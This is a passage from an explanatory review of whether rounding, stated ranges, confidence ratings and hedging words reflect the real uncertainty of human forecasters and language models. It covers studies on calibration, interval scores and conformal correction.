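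The threshold also depends on how much data there is. People who answered more questions appeared to use more bins, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly because larger samples make small losses detectable. The results are consistent with a loss that shrinks smoothly as the rounding step gets finer, with no point at which extra digits suddenly become meaningless. They also show that any loss from rounding to the nearest five percentage points is too small to matter for most purposes, except near 0% and 100%.

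### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is a crude test of precision for small sets of forecasts. If an event happens, rounding its forecast from 75% to 80% improves the score by luck, and rounding to a different increment might have made it worse. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023), a forum post with accompanying code, therefore proposes adding random noise to the forecasts and measuring how much can be added before the score gets worse.

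The method converts each probability p to its log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the step from 99% to 99.9% is larger than the step from 50% to 80%. It adds a random amount from an interval of width d, converts the result back to a probability and scores it. Repeating this and averaging the scores removes most of the effect of chance. The noise changes x by an average squared amount of d²/12, the same as rounding x to multiples of d would.

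niplav looked for the width at which the average logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, had worsened by 0.01. The answer was 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts and 1.28 for its prediction markets. It was 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1.32 for another site, PredictionBook. At a width of 1.2, a forecast of 50% could move anywhere between about 35% and 65%, and a forecast of 5% anywhere between about 3% and 9%.

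These widths look like a measure of how many digits deserve trust, but the algebra doesn't support that reading. In terms of x, the logarithmic penalty is

ln(1 + eˣ) if the event does not happen, and ln(1 + eˣ) − x if it does.

Noise that averages zero leaves the average of x unchanged, so it raises the expected penalty by the same amount whether or not the event happens. The width therefore depends only on how extreme the forecasts are. Reversing every outcome in the dataset would make good forecasters terrible but leave their "precision" unchanged. niplav concluded that the markets were more precise than the surveys, but the result implies only that the markets' probabilities were closer to 50%.

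A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* suspected something like this, and wondered whether forecasts that were perfectly calibrated to any number of digits would produce different graphs. They wouldn't if they were equally extreme. The commenter also questioned the post's main example, an imaginary forecaster called Omar who gives probabilities like 24.566% but whose forecasts are no better than random within any ten-point interval. If events he puts at 25% happen more often than events he puts at 5%, then events he puts at 15% must happen at a different rate from at least one of the two, so his forecasts must be informative within at least one ten-point interval.

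The rounding test has faults, but its results depend on whether the forecasts came true. With hundreds of thousands of forecasts, the luck that niplav was concerned about mostly averages out.

### Whether people round more when they know less

Rounding can signal uncertainty only if round numbers come from people who are less sure. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, checked this with a long-running US survey of economists. The economists give point forecasts of inflation and unemployment. They also give the probabilities that inflation and economic growth will fall in various ranges, which show how uncertain each economist feels.

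Clements counted a point forecast as round if it was a multiple of half a percentage point. Between 17% and 19% of all forecasts were round. Among forecasts given to one decimal place, the share was 22% to 25%, not much more than the 20% expected by chance. Economists who felt more uncertain than their colleagues did not round more. Economists rounded forecasts for the following year less often when they made them late in the year. At times when general economic uncertainty was higher, they rounded some forecasts more often and others less often. By contrast, earlier work by Carola Binder, which Clements cites, found that nearly half of consumers' inflation forecasts were multiples of 5% and that more uncertain consumers were more likely to round.

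The economists did round their probabilities. About 85% of the chances they gave for a fall in economic output in the current quarter were multiples of 5%. Here, too, Clements found little sign that uncertainty explained the rounding. Only one of his models suggested that it did. That model divided the responses into a group that rounds to multiples of five and a group that doesn't, and the first group's answers fitted a wider spread of beliefs. He had too few responses to check whether rounding rose and fell with uncertainty over time.

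Economists who rounded their probabilities more were also less accurate, which could mean either that rounding reduces accuracy or that weaker forecasters round more. Clements estimated unrounded probabilities from the economists' own growth forecasts. These were more accurate than the reported probabilities for 27 of 36 economists, and by more than 10% for 16 of them. But when he simulated forecasters who used their information well and then rounded, the rounding worsened their scores by less than half a percentage point, so most of the accuracy gap came from poor use of information.

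The simulated loss roughly matches the d²/12 rule. In one version, forecasters rounded to the nearest ten points 40% of the time, which should add 0.4 × 0.01/12, or 0.0003, to the Brier score.

For someone reading an economist's forecast, then, "2.5%" says little about whether the economist is less sure than a colleague who wrote "2.4%".

### A reader who always finds the midpoint

All of these tests measure accuracy as if the reader understood the forecast exactly as intended. When Friedman and colleagues turn a forecast into one of seven phrases, they score it as though the reader took the phrase to mean the midpoint of its official range. Their paper opens with a case in which a reader misunderstood a forecast put into words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy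 in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

If Kennedy understood the phrase as 60%, he was 30 points away from what his advisers believed. If 30% was the right probability, that error would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score, about fifty times as much as rounding into seven equal bins. A reader could also trust "31.4%" too much, and a test without readers wouldn't measure that error either.

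The forecasters were also people choosing from a full percentage scale. Friedman and colleagues note that using words or coarser numbers might have changed how the forecasters thought, but nobody was randomly assigned to use them. The forecasters were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed.

### Forecasts and estimates by language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the same test on language models' recorded probabilities or on their estimates of quantities. The data for such a test exist. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) scored twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions, and the best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. If o3's forecasts were well calibrated and evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest ten percentage points would worsen that score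 by about 0.6%.

Anyone running such a test would have to choose whether to round the individual forecasts or their average. Lu asked each model for five forecasts per question and averaged them. If the five answers were 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, the average would be 14%, even though every answer was a multiple of 5%. The last digit of the average reflects how the answers varied, so rounding it might lose information that no single answer showed.

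Several experiments are related to this question but don't answer it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four models from 2024. One addition warned against a bias towards round numbers, and it worsened the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the warning could change the whole forecast as well as its last digit. The same problem affects *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which found that models strayed further from the mathematically correct probability when they had to answer on a smaller scale.

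The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) does nearly the opposite of rounding. It averages the probabilities that GPT-4o might have given, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one, instead of taking the top answer. Its Brier score was 0.186, 19% better than the ordinary model's. This suggests that a single reply leaves out useful information, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models turn a number into a probability word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. This measures what is lost in the wording, but does not check the forecasts against outcomes.

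Even less is known about the effect of rounding on estimates of quantities. Friedman and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their method to figures such as the cost of a policy. To apply it to a language model, researchers would collect the model's estimates of quantities whose true values are known, round the estimates to one or two significant figures, and compare the errors before and after rounding. The result may differ from that for human probabilities, because a model that consistently guesses too high or favours certain numbers would break the assumptions behind the d²/12 rule.

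## How often models' stated ranges contain the true value

A model can round an estimate to a sensible number of digits only if it can also estimate roughly how wrong it may be. Qin and Andriushchenko tested this ability by asking 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions resolved by news events between September 2025 and January 2026. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. At the lower end, DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%.

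A typical question asked for the world's silver supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. The models' training data ended before September 2025, but they could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles before answering. Some questions seem closer to lookups than forecasts. For example, one asked how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 from the Air India crash that June, so the archive probably held a good answer. Such questions make it easier to give a range that contains the true value, so the models may do worse when they can't look up the answer.

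### Charging for width and for misses

To penalise wide ranges as well as misses, Qin and Andriushchenko also used the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from L to U and a true value y, the score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside the range).

Here α is the share of ranges that the confidence level allows to miss the true value. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better.

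Suppose again that the city buys 230,000 cups of coffee a day. A range of 130,000 to 380,000 contains the true value, so its score is its width, 250,000. A range of 150,000 to 220,000 is narrower but misses by 10,000, so it scores 70,000 + 20 × 10,000 = 270,000, which is slightly worse. The range of 1,000 to 50 million scores almost 50 million.

With this multiplier, an honest range gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one cup adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 points if the truth lies above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of the truth lying above is more than 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should.

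Scores in cups can't be averaged with scores in ounces of silver, so Qin and Andriushchenko first took logarithms of all three numbers, which makes the score measure ratios. With natural logarithms, the first two café ranges score 1.07 and 1.27. GPT-5.4's average was much worse, at 7.32, but a few large misses can produce an average that high, because missing by a factor of ten adds 46 points to a single question.

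The interval score also separates models with similar coverage. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on both measures, with wide ranges that still missed the true value about a third of the time.

### Where the ranges fail

Models' ranges contained the true value less often as the quantities got larger. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' ranges did so less than 50% of the time.

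Models' ranges contained the true value more often when the prompt named a confidence level. When the prompt asked for a range without one, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A range that a chatbot gives unasked, like GPT-5.1's for the population of Montreal, is therefore probably narrower than one the user requests at 90% confidence. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% widened their ranges as the requested confidence rose, but not enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%.

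All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were worse, which would have to be true for range width to be a useful guide to rounding. However, Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value would increase both figures, so part of the trend may be an artefact of this division.

Coverage was far lower in a test on population statistics. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models 400 questions drawn from personality, health and job-market data, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

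The wording of the questions may partly explain this. The example prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey statistics normally covers only the error from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. With 500 respondents, that error is at most about four percentage points either way. A model that interpreted the phrase this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate of the percentage was unreliable. But some of the models' estimates were also badly wrong. On the health questions scored as percentages, their median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

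More reasoning did not reliably improve coverage. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider ranges when they reasoned for longer, but these ranges did not consistently contain the true value more often. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly rose for GPT-5.1.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked older models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, for a full probability distribution instead of a range. The 178 quantities were averages for unusual groups, such as the mean weight of American adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. A model's estimate was about as accurate as the average from measuring five people in the group. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people has a standard error of about 9 kg, so a model that answers "87.3 kg" should probably say "about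 90 kg".

The models' confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. This is harder to correct than low coverage. If a model's ranges are all too narrow by the same factor, a developer can widen them by that factor, but no multiplier can show which estimates are less accurate.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models tables of synthetic data and asked them to estimate effects, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its median error was 0.084 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the quantity. Its combined score, which adds penalties for wide ranges and for ranges that miss the true value, was 0.507, and those penalties presumably account for most of the difference. The combined score does not measure how often the ranges contained the true value, and estimating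 an effect from supplied data is a different task from guessing a city's coffee consumption.

### What overconfidence costs in digits

These results give a rough estimate of how many digits a model would keep. If a model's errors are normally distributed and its ranges are all too narrow by the same factor, that factor can be calculated from the coverage. A true 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. A range with 79.1% coverage extends only 1.256, so it is too narrow by a factor of 1.3.

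If a model's stated range were too narrow and the model used it to choose a rounding step of 1, 10, 100 and so on, the step would sometimes be too fine. The average number of surplus digits is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the range is too narrow.

| Model and test | Stated confidence | Coverage | Ranges too narrow by a factor of | Surplus digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
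| DeepSeek v3.2, Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9.5% | 16 | 1.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would keep one digit too many in about one answer in eight, a minor fault compared with printing "221,340". Haiku would always keep at least one digit too many. Choosing the number of digits is much easier than stating a 90% range, because each digit covers a factor of ten, so a model that misjudges its error by a third will usually still choose the same number of digits. The calculation is optimistic for every model, since it assumes that the ranges widen in proportion to the error in the estimates.

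### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues built their test, FermiEval, from questions in the Science Olympiad, a school competition. They used 500 questions for testing and kept another 500 for developing corrections. The models answered with two whole numbers, L and U, which stood for a range from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ. A model with enough confidence in one power of ten could give the same number twice. In the café example, "5 and 5" would mean hundreds of thousands of cups, and "4 and 6" would extend the range by a power of ten in each direction.

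The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap and now old. On average, their 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time, and the confidence level requested hardly affected how often the ranges were right. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The coarseness of a scale in whole powers of ten doesn't explain the flat coverage. A model that was 92% sure of a single power should give only that power for a 90% range and add another for a 95% range. Over 500 questions, many ranges should have widened in this way.

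Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "14 and 15" would have been right, but the key would count it as a miss. This is one of only four questions the paper prints as examples, and the number of similar errors among the other questions is unknown. The exact figure of 65% might depend on this key, but the finding of overconfidence doesn't, because tests with official statistics and news events also show it.

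Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same flat pattern on almost 7,000 questions from finance, medicine and general knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 69% of the time at the 60% level and 67% of the time at the 95% level, so the model was underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second. On the financial questions, its ranges contained the true value between 16% and 21% of the time at all five levels.

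Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the width of the ranges and the requested confidence, with every coefficient within about 0.01 of zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers ran from single digits to nearly ten trillion. A few enormous ranges would dominate the calculation even if the model had widened every range by half when asked for more confidence. The stronger evidence is that the ranges contained the true value about equally often at every requested confidence level. Many of the questions had exact answers, such as the number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine, so they tested recall as much as estimation.

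The models in both studies are now old. The newer models in Qin and Andriushchenko's test did adjust their ranges to the requested confidence level, but not enough.

### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose the "perception tunnel" as an explanation for flat coverage. They suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but that the model uses only a slice of it each time it answers. The slice has a random position and contains a fixed share β of the probability. The model then gives a correct 90% or 99% range for that slice and ignores the rest of the distribution.

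If the full distribution is well calibrated, the coverage will be β times the requested confidence. With β = 0.65, that is

0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5%, 0.65 × 0.95 = 61.8%, 0.65 × 0.99 = 64.4%.

Coverage rises by only six percentage points as the requested confidence goes from 90% to 99%, and it cannot exceed 65% at any requested level. GPT-4o mini's coverage of 63%, 59% and 64% is within about two standard errors of these values for a test of 500 questions. But a model whose ranges did not depend on the requested percentage would also produce flat coverage.

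Under this hypothesis, the slice moves between answers, so somebody could recover a 90% range for the full distribution by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. They would take the value that 5% of the lower ends fall below and the value that 5% of the upper ends exceed. With β = 0.65, a single answer's lower end falls between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution. Five per cent of the way along that span is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the percentile required. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β, but they didn't test repeated sampling because of its cost.

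Bahaj and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a partial check. They took three of GPT-4o mini's ranges for the same question and merged them, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. Three random positions span, on average, half of the room available, so under the hypothesis merging should add (1 − β)/2 to the coverage. For 90% ranges the results were:

| Questions | One range | Three merged, if the hypothesis holds | Three merged, observed |
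|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Medicine | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Finance | 19% | 58% | 35% |

Merging the ranges helped, but in every case by less than expected under the hypothesis, and by much less on the financial questions. Either the ranges vary less than the hypothesis requires, or the distribution behind them is wrong. Both seem likely when the model's training data didn't include the figure. If its estimates of a company's revenue center on 40 million and the true figure is 400 million, asking again will mostly produce another range around 40 million.

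### Widening ranges by past misses

A developer can correct overconfident ranges without knowing what causes them. The standard method, conformal prediction, measures how far the model's ranges miss on a calibration set of questions with known answers, then widens all future ranges accordingly.

Take nine Fermi questions and a target of 80%. For each question the developer records how many powers of ten the true answer lies outside the model's range, using a negative number if it lies inside and zero if it is on the edge. Sorted from best to worst, the records might be

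−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4.

The miss on a tenth question is equally likely to fall anywhere in this order, so there is an 80% chance that it is no larger than the eighth recorded miss, which is 2. The developer therefore extends every range by two powers of ten at each end. In general, with n calibration questions, the developer multiplies n + 1 by the target, rounds up, and extends each end by the recorded miss at that position. If the model had said "5 and 5" for the café, the corrected range would be 3 to 7, or between a thousand and ten million cups.

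Epstein and colleagues did this with their 500 spare questions and brought coverage close to the target at every level. Although the ranges became wider, the interval score also improved, by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

The corrected 99% ranges are still poor. Their average score was 119 powers of ten, the same as for ranges that always contain the true value and span 119 powers of ten. Extreme questions are probably the cause, since the test allowed answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. The formula widens every range based on the 496th of 500 records, so the amount depends on a few of the worst misses. Mistakes in the answer key can also widen the ranges.

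Hobor and colleagues rescaled every range by the same factor. Adding a fixed amount would make little sense when one answer is a percentage and the next is a salary. To find the factor, they divided each error in the calibration set by the width of the model's range, sorted the ratios and took the one at the position that matched the target coverage. Rescaling preserves any information in the original widths about which estimates are less reliable. Coverage rose from below 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model and dataset.

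Each combination had at most about 30 calibration questions, however, and at that size the rule for a 95% range always uses the largest error in the list. One outlier can then set the width of every range. With fewer than 19 questions, the position given by the rule is beyond the end of the list, so it can't guarantee 95%. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 questions.

The method also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set closely enough that, if the two were shuffled together, no one could tell them apart. This held in these experiments because the researchers split one collection of questions at random. It doesn't hold if a developer calibrates a chatbot on questions about pennies and tennis serves and a café owner then asks it about coffee.

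Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all questions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's study, models' ranges contained the true value much more often for small quantities than for large ones. A single correction fitted to both groups together would tend to make the ranges too wide for small numbers and leave them too narrow for large ones. A developer could calibrate the two groups separately if each had enough questions with known answers, but would need to repeat the calibration for each new version of the model.

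### Reading the range from token probabilities

Before writing each token (a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits), a language model gives every possible token a probability. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to get a range without asking the model for one. They told the model to answer with only the power of ten and took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then kept the tokens that were whole numbers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

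Suppose the probabilities for the café question were 70% for 5, 15% for 4, 10% for 6 and 5% for 3. To form a 90% range, one adds powers from most to least probable until their total probability passes 90%. The first two total 85% and the third brings the total to 95%, so the range runs from 4 to 6.

This raised GPT-4o mini's coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% for requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The model evidently had more information about its uncertainty than its written ranges reflected, much as Steyvers and colleagues found for questions with right and wrong answers. But coverage again barely changed between the 95% and 99% levels. At the 90% level, the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the added penalty for wider ranges was larger than the reduction in penalties for misses.

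The method needs no calibration set and very little computing, but it comes with no guarantee. It also requires an answer that fits into one token, such as a power of ten, which generally rules out answers like "221,340". Of the three main models in the test, only GPT-4o mini had enough token probabilities available.

### Asking for several estimates at once

A method that takes less compute is to ask a model for several estimates in a single reply and average them. People sometimes get closer to the true value by guessing twice and averaging the two guesses. In 2026, Jhang tested this on language models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. The models gave either one answer or five estimates with a weight for each.

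Of the 45 planned tests, some of which only measured biases in the single answers, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was harmful. In that test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Giving five estimates increased its error by about 10 percentage points. On the same task, Sonnet 5.5's error fell by about 4 points.

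In a follow-up experiment, Jhang traced part of the harm to the request for weights. Models that had to weight their five estimates made errors 2 to 4 points larger on three measures than models that only had to list them. Averaging the estimates with or without the weights changed the result by less than 0.1 points.

The order in which a model gives its estimates may also affect their accuracy. In a small pilot on probability problems told as stories, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 points when it gave a single answer and 19 points when it gave five unordered estimates, but only 7 points when it gave one answer first and then listed five in ascending order. The pilot had only four problems per condition, so this evidence is weak.

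Bahaj and colleagues got a similarly poor result when they showed GPT-4o mini several of its earlier ranges and asked for a better one. On general-knowledge questions, the new ranges contained the true value 59% of the time, down from 68%.

Averaging can also create false precision. In one of Jhang's examples, a model had to judge how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck for a living. It gave 2% as a single answer, and its five estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% had a weighted average of 1.925%. That average has three decimal places but leaves out the spread from 0.5% to 5%, which gives some idea of how uncertain the model was.

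## Whether models' round numbers and hedging words track their uncertainty

When a chatbot gives a single estimate without a range, as it often does, the user can judge its accuracy only by its form. The café owner may see "200,000", "221,340" or "about 200,000". The form is informative only if it varies with the model's error. If a model writes "about" before every estimate, or always rounds to one digit, the user can't use the wording or the rounding to tell good estimates from bad ones.

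Most of the evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers, where confidence is itself a number that the model can round like any other.

### A few favourite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer about 3,100 questions each and rate their confidence in every answer as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

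Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42%. Between 89% and 97% of each model's ratings were multiples of five, compared with 21% if the ratings were spread evenly.

The clustering was a problem because the most common confidence ratings were too high. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those it rated 95. Gemini was right on about 78% of all its answers, so a user learned almost nothing from a rating of 100.

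### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence ratings that are too high can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, but some of these can't be right. According to their other figures, about six in ten of Gemini's wrong answers had a rating of 100. A right answer can at best tie with those, so Gemini's AUROC could be at most about 0.62, but the paper gives 0.79. The figures for Qwen3-30B, whose most common rating was also 100, have the same problem.

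Their main measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people notice faint signals. It starts with a cut-off for "high confidence", say 90, and compares two shares:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers rated above 90) − z(share of wrong answers rated above 90).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If 84% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones are rated above the cut-off, meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0 and the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

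The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which measures how well the model does the task itself. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the ratings capture all the information the model had. This makes sense when the task is to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as a faint light from no light, because d′ then comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. A mathematics problem doesn't have two kinds of thing to tell apart, so the paper defines d′ with the same formula as meta-d′ but at a different cut-off. Its M-ratio therefore seems to compare the ratings with themselves.

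Ratings from 0 to 20 gave higher M-ratios than ratings from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Gemini's from 0.74 to 0.79. All seven models in this comparison, including a small extra model, gained between 0.03 and 0.08. Every model did worst on a scale from 0 to 5.

The 0 to 20 scale also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calculating that gap requires sorting the answers into bins by confidence, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on how the bins are chosen. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's gap on the general-knowledge questions fell from 8.2 to 5.4 percentage points. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8, so the benefit may be small.

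### Asking for a coarser answer is not rounding

The scale from 0 to 20 has 21 possible ratings, the same number as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100. Since 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings were already multiples of five, rounding them all to multiples of five would have changed at most 6%. Any improvement must therefore have come mostly from the model giving different ratings.

Rounding a model's ratings afterwards applies a fixed rule to them. It turns 94 and 96 into 95, but it can never rank a right answer above a wrong one that had the same rating. Asking the model for a coarser rating changes the prompt, and therefore the whole process that produces the number. A model that habitually gives 95 has to give something else on the new scale.

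Shortening the scale weakens the preference for multiples of five but doesn't remove it. On the longer scale, LLaMA-4-Maverick gave multiples of five 92% of the probability assigned to its most likely ratings. On the 0 to 20 scale they still got 67%, though they now represented 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Dai and Wang also tried unusual ranges such as 3 to 38, in which only seven of the 36 values are multiples of five. Those seven made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, and up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top.

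A coarser scale can also make answers worse. Jhang found that it led to larger errors in probabilities that models had to calculate, even though the models copied percentages from the question much less often. This is compatible with Dai and Wang's result, because a model's ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones better while its calculated probabilities become less accurate.

For the café owner, this means that telling a model to "answer to the nearest 100,000" risks changing the estimate itself. A program that rounds 221,340 will always return 200,000, but a model asked for only one digit might skip the multiplication and say 300,000. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on quantities, so a developer who only wants fewer digits should probably round in code.

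### Picking a number

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that language models avoided round numbers when asked for a random whole number, for example between 1 and 100. He tested 18 families of models whose weights are public. For 15 of them, he could compare the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version then trained to follow instructions.

Earlier studies had asked a model for a number many times and counted the replies. Ansari avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of each number from the model's token probabilities. Base models gave multiples of ten, excluding the ends of the range, 0.92 to 1.12 times the probability they would have if every number were equally likely. Instruction-trained models gave them only 0 to 0.12 times that probability, and almost never picked the lowest or highest number. The most common favourite among these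 models was 42 for the range 1 to 100. One small Google model, asked for a number between 1 and 30, picked 17 almost every time.

A random pick has no true value, so there is no uncertainty for its digits to reflect. The model only has to choose a number that looks random, and 42 looks more random than 50. An estimate does have a true value, and people often round the estimates they write down, so a model may have learned to round from human text. This explanation is a guess, and the two studies used mostly different models. But the results do show that the kind of request can determine whether a number is round, regardless of what the model knows, so figures like 37 and 95 may both come from habit.

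Advising someone how to divide up an investment is somewhere between picking a number and estimating one. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that all of GPT-4o's percentages were multiples of five, as were 89% to 97% of those from the GPT-5.4 models. When the models had to search the web, the GPT-5.4 share fell to between 63% and 69%. The models may have used finer numbers because they knew more, or they may have copied unround percentages from the pages they found. Neither explanation can be checked against a true value, because an allocation doesn't have one.

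### Words for probabilities

Words such as "likely" could be a better signal of uncertainty than numbers if models and readers mean the same thing by them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models what probability they would assign to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated each question ten times. It compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people.

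The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at 51% for the models and 37% for people. The 37% is an average across people who disagree, since some take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

Models also tended to give higher numbers than people for every word except the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For example, the human values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85, whereas the models' values add up to about 96. A reader who sees "unlikely" will therefore assume a somewhat lower chance than the model assigns to the word. When the researchers had models convert numbers to words and back, most models ended up near the number they started from, but a few did no better than chance.

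A model could define "likely" exactly as people do and still attach it to wrong answers. To test for this, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of uncertainty and the probabilities people assign to them, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression. They then asked models to answer questions using such expressions, converted the expressions to the human probabilities, and checked whether these were higher for right answers.

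Models' hedging words separated right from wrong answers better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's hedging words did this better than two standard methods based on token probabilities and repeated sampling, but on a set of school mathematics problems they did worse than guessing.

Duan and colleagues then dropped the human values and calculated new ones for each model, choosing those that best predicted which answers were right. If a model's "possible" answers are right 80% of the time, for example, the word gets a high value. The method pulls the values of words with similar meanings towards each other so that rare expressions don't get extreme values. With the new values, the wording of one answer was about as informative as methods that need several answers to the same question.

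So a model's hedging words do contain information about how reliable an answer is, but readers can't interpret some of it because they don't know, for example, how often the claims that model calls "possible" turn out to be true.

### Whether the code is stable

Even if a model uses hedging words differently from people, readers might still be able to learn what it means by them if it used each word in the same way everywhere. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence when unsure.

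To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers asked the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If eight of ten did not, the confidence was 0.8. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing "probably" to estimate what level of internal confidence the word stands for in that model, on that set of questions. They averaged sentences without any such expression separately.

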